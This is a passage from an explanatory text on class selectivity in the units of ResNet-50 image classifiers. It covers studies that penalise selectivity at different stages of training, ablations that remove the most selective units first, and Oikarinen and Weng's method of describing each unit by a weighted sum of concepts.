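It is puzzling that networks learn so much selectivity if they can do without it. Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in ten ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training pictures). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

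They then applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the early and intermediate layers only. The result depended on when it began:

- **From the start of training:** accuracy was significantly lower throughout.
- **From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5:** the network did almost as well as one with no penalty.

When the penalty was applied only for the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. With α = −1, the starting time made little difference. This helps reconcile the results with those of Leavitt and Morcos, who applied the penalty throughout training and found that mild versions did no harm.

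Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity in the early and intermediate layers is useful at the beginning of training, and that the selectivity in the finished network is largely left over from then. The same penalty was almost harmless one epoch later, which supports this conclusion. But strongly promoting selectivity during the first few epochs also harmed training, so perhaps any strong interference at that stage does damage, whether or not it removes something the network needs.

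Their ablations gave similar results. In the early and intermediate layers, removing the most selective units first did more harm early in training than later, but even then it did less harm than removing units in random order. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective units first did more harm than random order throughout training. At least in a ResNet-50, a high index is therefore better evidence that a unit has a role if the unit is near the output than if it is in an earlier layer.

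### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations

To measure how much a unit's strongest activations contribute to its role, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, removed the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded the effect on each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Their measure of impact combines the changes in accuracy and loss, and counts helpful and harmful effects alike. They then ranked the pictures by the unit's activation and added up the impact from the top down:

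| Pictures that activate the unit most | Share of impact, first convolutional layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Across all units, a picture among the 100 that activate a unit most strongly has about eight times the impact of an average picture. But there are so few of these pictures that almost all of the impact comes from the rest.

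Even if the 50 pictures in the preferred class were the ones that activated a unit most, they would account for less than 1.5 percent of an average unit's impact. A label based on that one class, such as "beagle", could correctly describe what activates the unit most and still leave out nearly everything the unit does.

The figures may overstate the importance of weak activations, because they come from setting units to zero. If a unit outputs about 10 for every picture, setting it to zero disturbs the network's response to every picture, even if later layers use only the unit's rare peaks. Counting harmful effects as impact also makes small random changes add up over thousands of pictures instead of cancelling out.

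Weaker activations can also have a clear meaning. Unit 136, in the last group of layers, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Its preferred class would probably be related to snow or skiing, and the class name would not indicate the response to animals. Another unit, 140, responds to birds at all levels of activation, but the kind of bird varies with the level. "Bird" describes this unit well, but the name of the species with the highest average activation would be too narrow.

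Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each unit by a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. For unit 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They fit the weights to the unit's whole range of activations on 70 percent of the pictures and use 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing.

One of Oikarinen and Weng's tests connects a label directly to the unit's role by replacing the unit's real activation with a predicted one and measuring how well the network still works. A separate image-and-text model estimates how likely each concept is to be present in a picture, and the weighted sum turns these estimates into the predicted activation. Oikarinen and Weng's descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier labelling methods. A class name can be tested in the same way by treating it as a sum with only one concept.
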